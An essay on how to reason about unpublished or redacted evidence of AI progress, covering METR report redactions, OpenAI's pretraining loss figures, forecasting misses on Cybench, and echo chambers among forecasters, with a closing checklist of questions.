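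Redactions don't always matter this much. METR ran an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't tell from blacked-out text whether the missing information matters, so a reviewer's statement about what the redactions affected can be more useful than many of the remaining pages.

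### OpenAI's pretraining record

Later in November, OpenAI published some of the kind of data that Anthropic had kept back. AI companies normally treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. They measure pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, and reports their log-perplexity, also called loss:

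log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next)

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, where lower is better. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the right continuation rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%.

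OpenAI's chart of these figures shows a steep acceleration in 2026. Before publication, nobody outside the company could have seen the acceleration from its test scores alone, because those also reflect later stages of training.

If OpenAI had published the record a year earlier, though, it would have looked like evidence of slow progress. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason before answering. OpenAI's secrecy hid this near standstill in pretraining before it hid an acceleration in 2026. Anyone who assumed that secrecy always hides faster progress would have been wrong about pretraining in 2025.

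The record has weaknesses. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Zvi doubts but thinks possible. OpenAI admits that there is little test data. The figures also leave out reasoning, which greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. They don't confirm METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, since OpenAI attributes its own acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation.

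Pachocki acknowledged that publishing would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. He wants companies to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and a steep curve supports the case for limits. OpenAI therefore had more reason to publish a steep curve than a flat one. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but companies that haven't published may not have similar curves.

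Microsoft soon reported 0.819 for its own base model, close to the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic hadn't published a figure, and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin strongly suspects that the unredacted METR report contains one. Calvin argues that OpenAI's decision shows such numbers can't be very sensitive commercially. But Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and Zvi notes that it was in a legally required quiet period until 14 December. A new figure would also raise the question of why it wasn't in the documents for investors. Those rules would discourage Anthropic from publishing either an impressive number or a disappointing one, so its silence in early December was about equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio close to 1). If the silence continues well into 2027, the legal explanation will be weaker, though Anthropic may prefer other measures.

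### A wrong theory of silence

A plausible theory of companies' motives can make a forecast worse, as it did for the cybersecurity test Cybench. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the best score anyone would report by the end of 2025, and their median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen rationales and found two main reasons for the low forecasts. Some respondents thought the tasks were very hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

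The second argument can move a forecast a long way. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 82% if companies report their best results, and expects the record to stay at 35% if they don't. With a 43% chance of secrecy, the average is

0.57 × 82% + 0.43 × 35% ≈ 62%

which was the survey's median. This forecaster would have been exactly right about AI's ability and still missed by 20 points because of a mistaken view about publication. We don't know whether any respondent reasoned this way, and the median also reflects people who thought the test was hard. But someone who read 62% as a forecast of what AI would be able to do could have misunderstood it.

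Respondents may have made a smaller mistake of the same kind when they didn't expect OpenAI to raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which it did. Epoch AI thinks some of them overestimated the company's incentive to understate the danger, but says this can't be the whole explanation because the incentive was the same in other areas. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for AI acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both.

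Epoch AI's comparison is a useful check on any explanation of why a result went unpublished. A motive strong enough to suppress one result should usually suppress similar results too. A company that has published embarrassing scores before will probably do so again, and anyone who predicts otherwise needs a reason specific to the new case.

### Unexplained views in both camps

In December 2024, the writer Kaj Sotala posted a question on the forum LessWrong titled *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines?* Many people there expected AGI within about five years, but Sotala often saw them give little support for that view. Some said they had thought about it a lot but weren't going to explain their reasoning. Others pointed out that people at AI companies believed it, or felt that recent progress made it likely.

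A person may have good reasons not to explain a forecast, such as a confidentiality agreement or a worry that the explanation would help someone build dangerous AI sooner. But readers can't distinguish them from someone whose confidence comes mostly from what their friends believe, so an unexplained date deserves about the same weight as any other unexplained forecast from someone with the same track record. METR's assessment suggests that insiders sometimes know something important, but Amodei's failed prediction that AI would write 90% of code suggests that they can also be overconfident.

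It often helps to ask for a partial explanation, because someone who can't describe an experiment can usually still say that their view rests on one. When Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Mythos had made them about four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to explain why it believed this, even if some of the evidence was hard to convey or had to be redacted. It also suggested that a third party run the surveys.

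People who think AI is about to transform the world have an urgent reason to write about it, but sceptics who expect the next few years to be fairly ordinary will probably work on something else. If they did write about it, they might have to explain why each new result doesn't change much, and then do it again a month later. As a result, there may be few long analyses of why AI won't advance quickly, even if many researchers could write a good one.

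Suppose 100 researchers have a strong argument for fast progress and another 100 have an equally strong argument against it. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second write theirs up, a reader will find 30 analyses for fast progress and 10 against. The imbalance comes entirely from how often each group writes up its argument. Counting analyses is therefore a poor way to choose between the two sides, and it is better to read the best two or three from each.

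Some sceptics do write at length. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to show whether AI could replace workers, and that the human completion times it compares AI with come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR had been open about the first problem, but Witkin thinks it was less open about the second. Naam's critique of the same graph uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has. If Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, this gap will make AI progress look slower than it is.

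### Closed circles

Even a published analysis may not reach the reader. Suppose you follow ten writers who all expect fast progress, and each has a 5% chance of passing on a strong argument for a slowdown. If they choose independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will mention it. If eight of them only repeat what the other two have noticed, the chance is 10%. In that case, if you started with a 30% credence that such an argument exists, hearing nothing should lower it only to 28%. A sceptic whose ten favourite writers all dismiss AI is equally unlikely to hear a good argument for fast progress.

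People in such a circle can also mislead each other without hiding anything. Each assumes that someone else would have mentioned a serious problem, so nobody looks for one. Their shared confidence then seems to confirm that there isn't one.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways people become cut off from opposing views. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear the other side, perhaps just because they chose sources they liked, while people in an echo chamber may hear it but have learned to distrust anyone who disagrees. Following a few good writers from the other camp can fix a bubble but not an echo chamber, because someone who believes that every sceptic is ignorant, or that everyone worried about AI is selling something, will dismiss the missing analysis when they read it.

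Treating silence as evidence can itself keep people from seeing strong arguments. Someone who concludes that no strong argument for a slowdown exists may assume the next one they see contains a mistake and not read it. After a year, they will still have seen no strong argument, but only because they didn't read the ones that reached them. If silence has lowered your credence that a strong argument exists to 18%, you should still expect to be wrong about one time in five when you conclude that there is none, so a new argument deserves a proper reading.

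### Questions to ask before relying on silence

Before you treat a missing analysis as evidence about AI progress, it is worth asking:

- **Who would have the evidence?** Anyone can analyse public test scores, but only a company's staff would know about a failed training run.
- **Were they free to publish?** If a contract or a share offering would have kept them quiet whatever they found, their silence is almost no evidence.
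- **Would publishing have helped them?** If a company could have proved something flattering at little cost and didn't, the flattering claim is probably false. If the proof would have shown rivals how to catch up, the company may be silent because the result was good.
- **What have they done before?** A company that has published both good and bad results of the same kind probably has no new result, or hasn't got round to publishing it.
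- **Has an outsider seen what is missing?** A reviewer's statement about how the hidden evidence changed their mind is usually better than your own guess at what it contains.
- **Would your sources have told you?** Think of the last strong argument against your view, and check whether you heard it from someone who shares that view or had to find it yourself.
- **Have you searched?** Look for the analysis under the terms that its author would use, and ask someone who disagrees with you for the best version they know. If you have done neither, what you have noticed may only be that nobody sent it to you.
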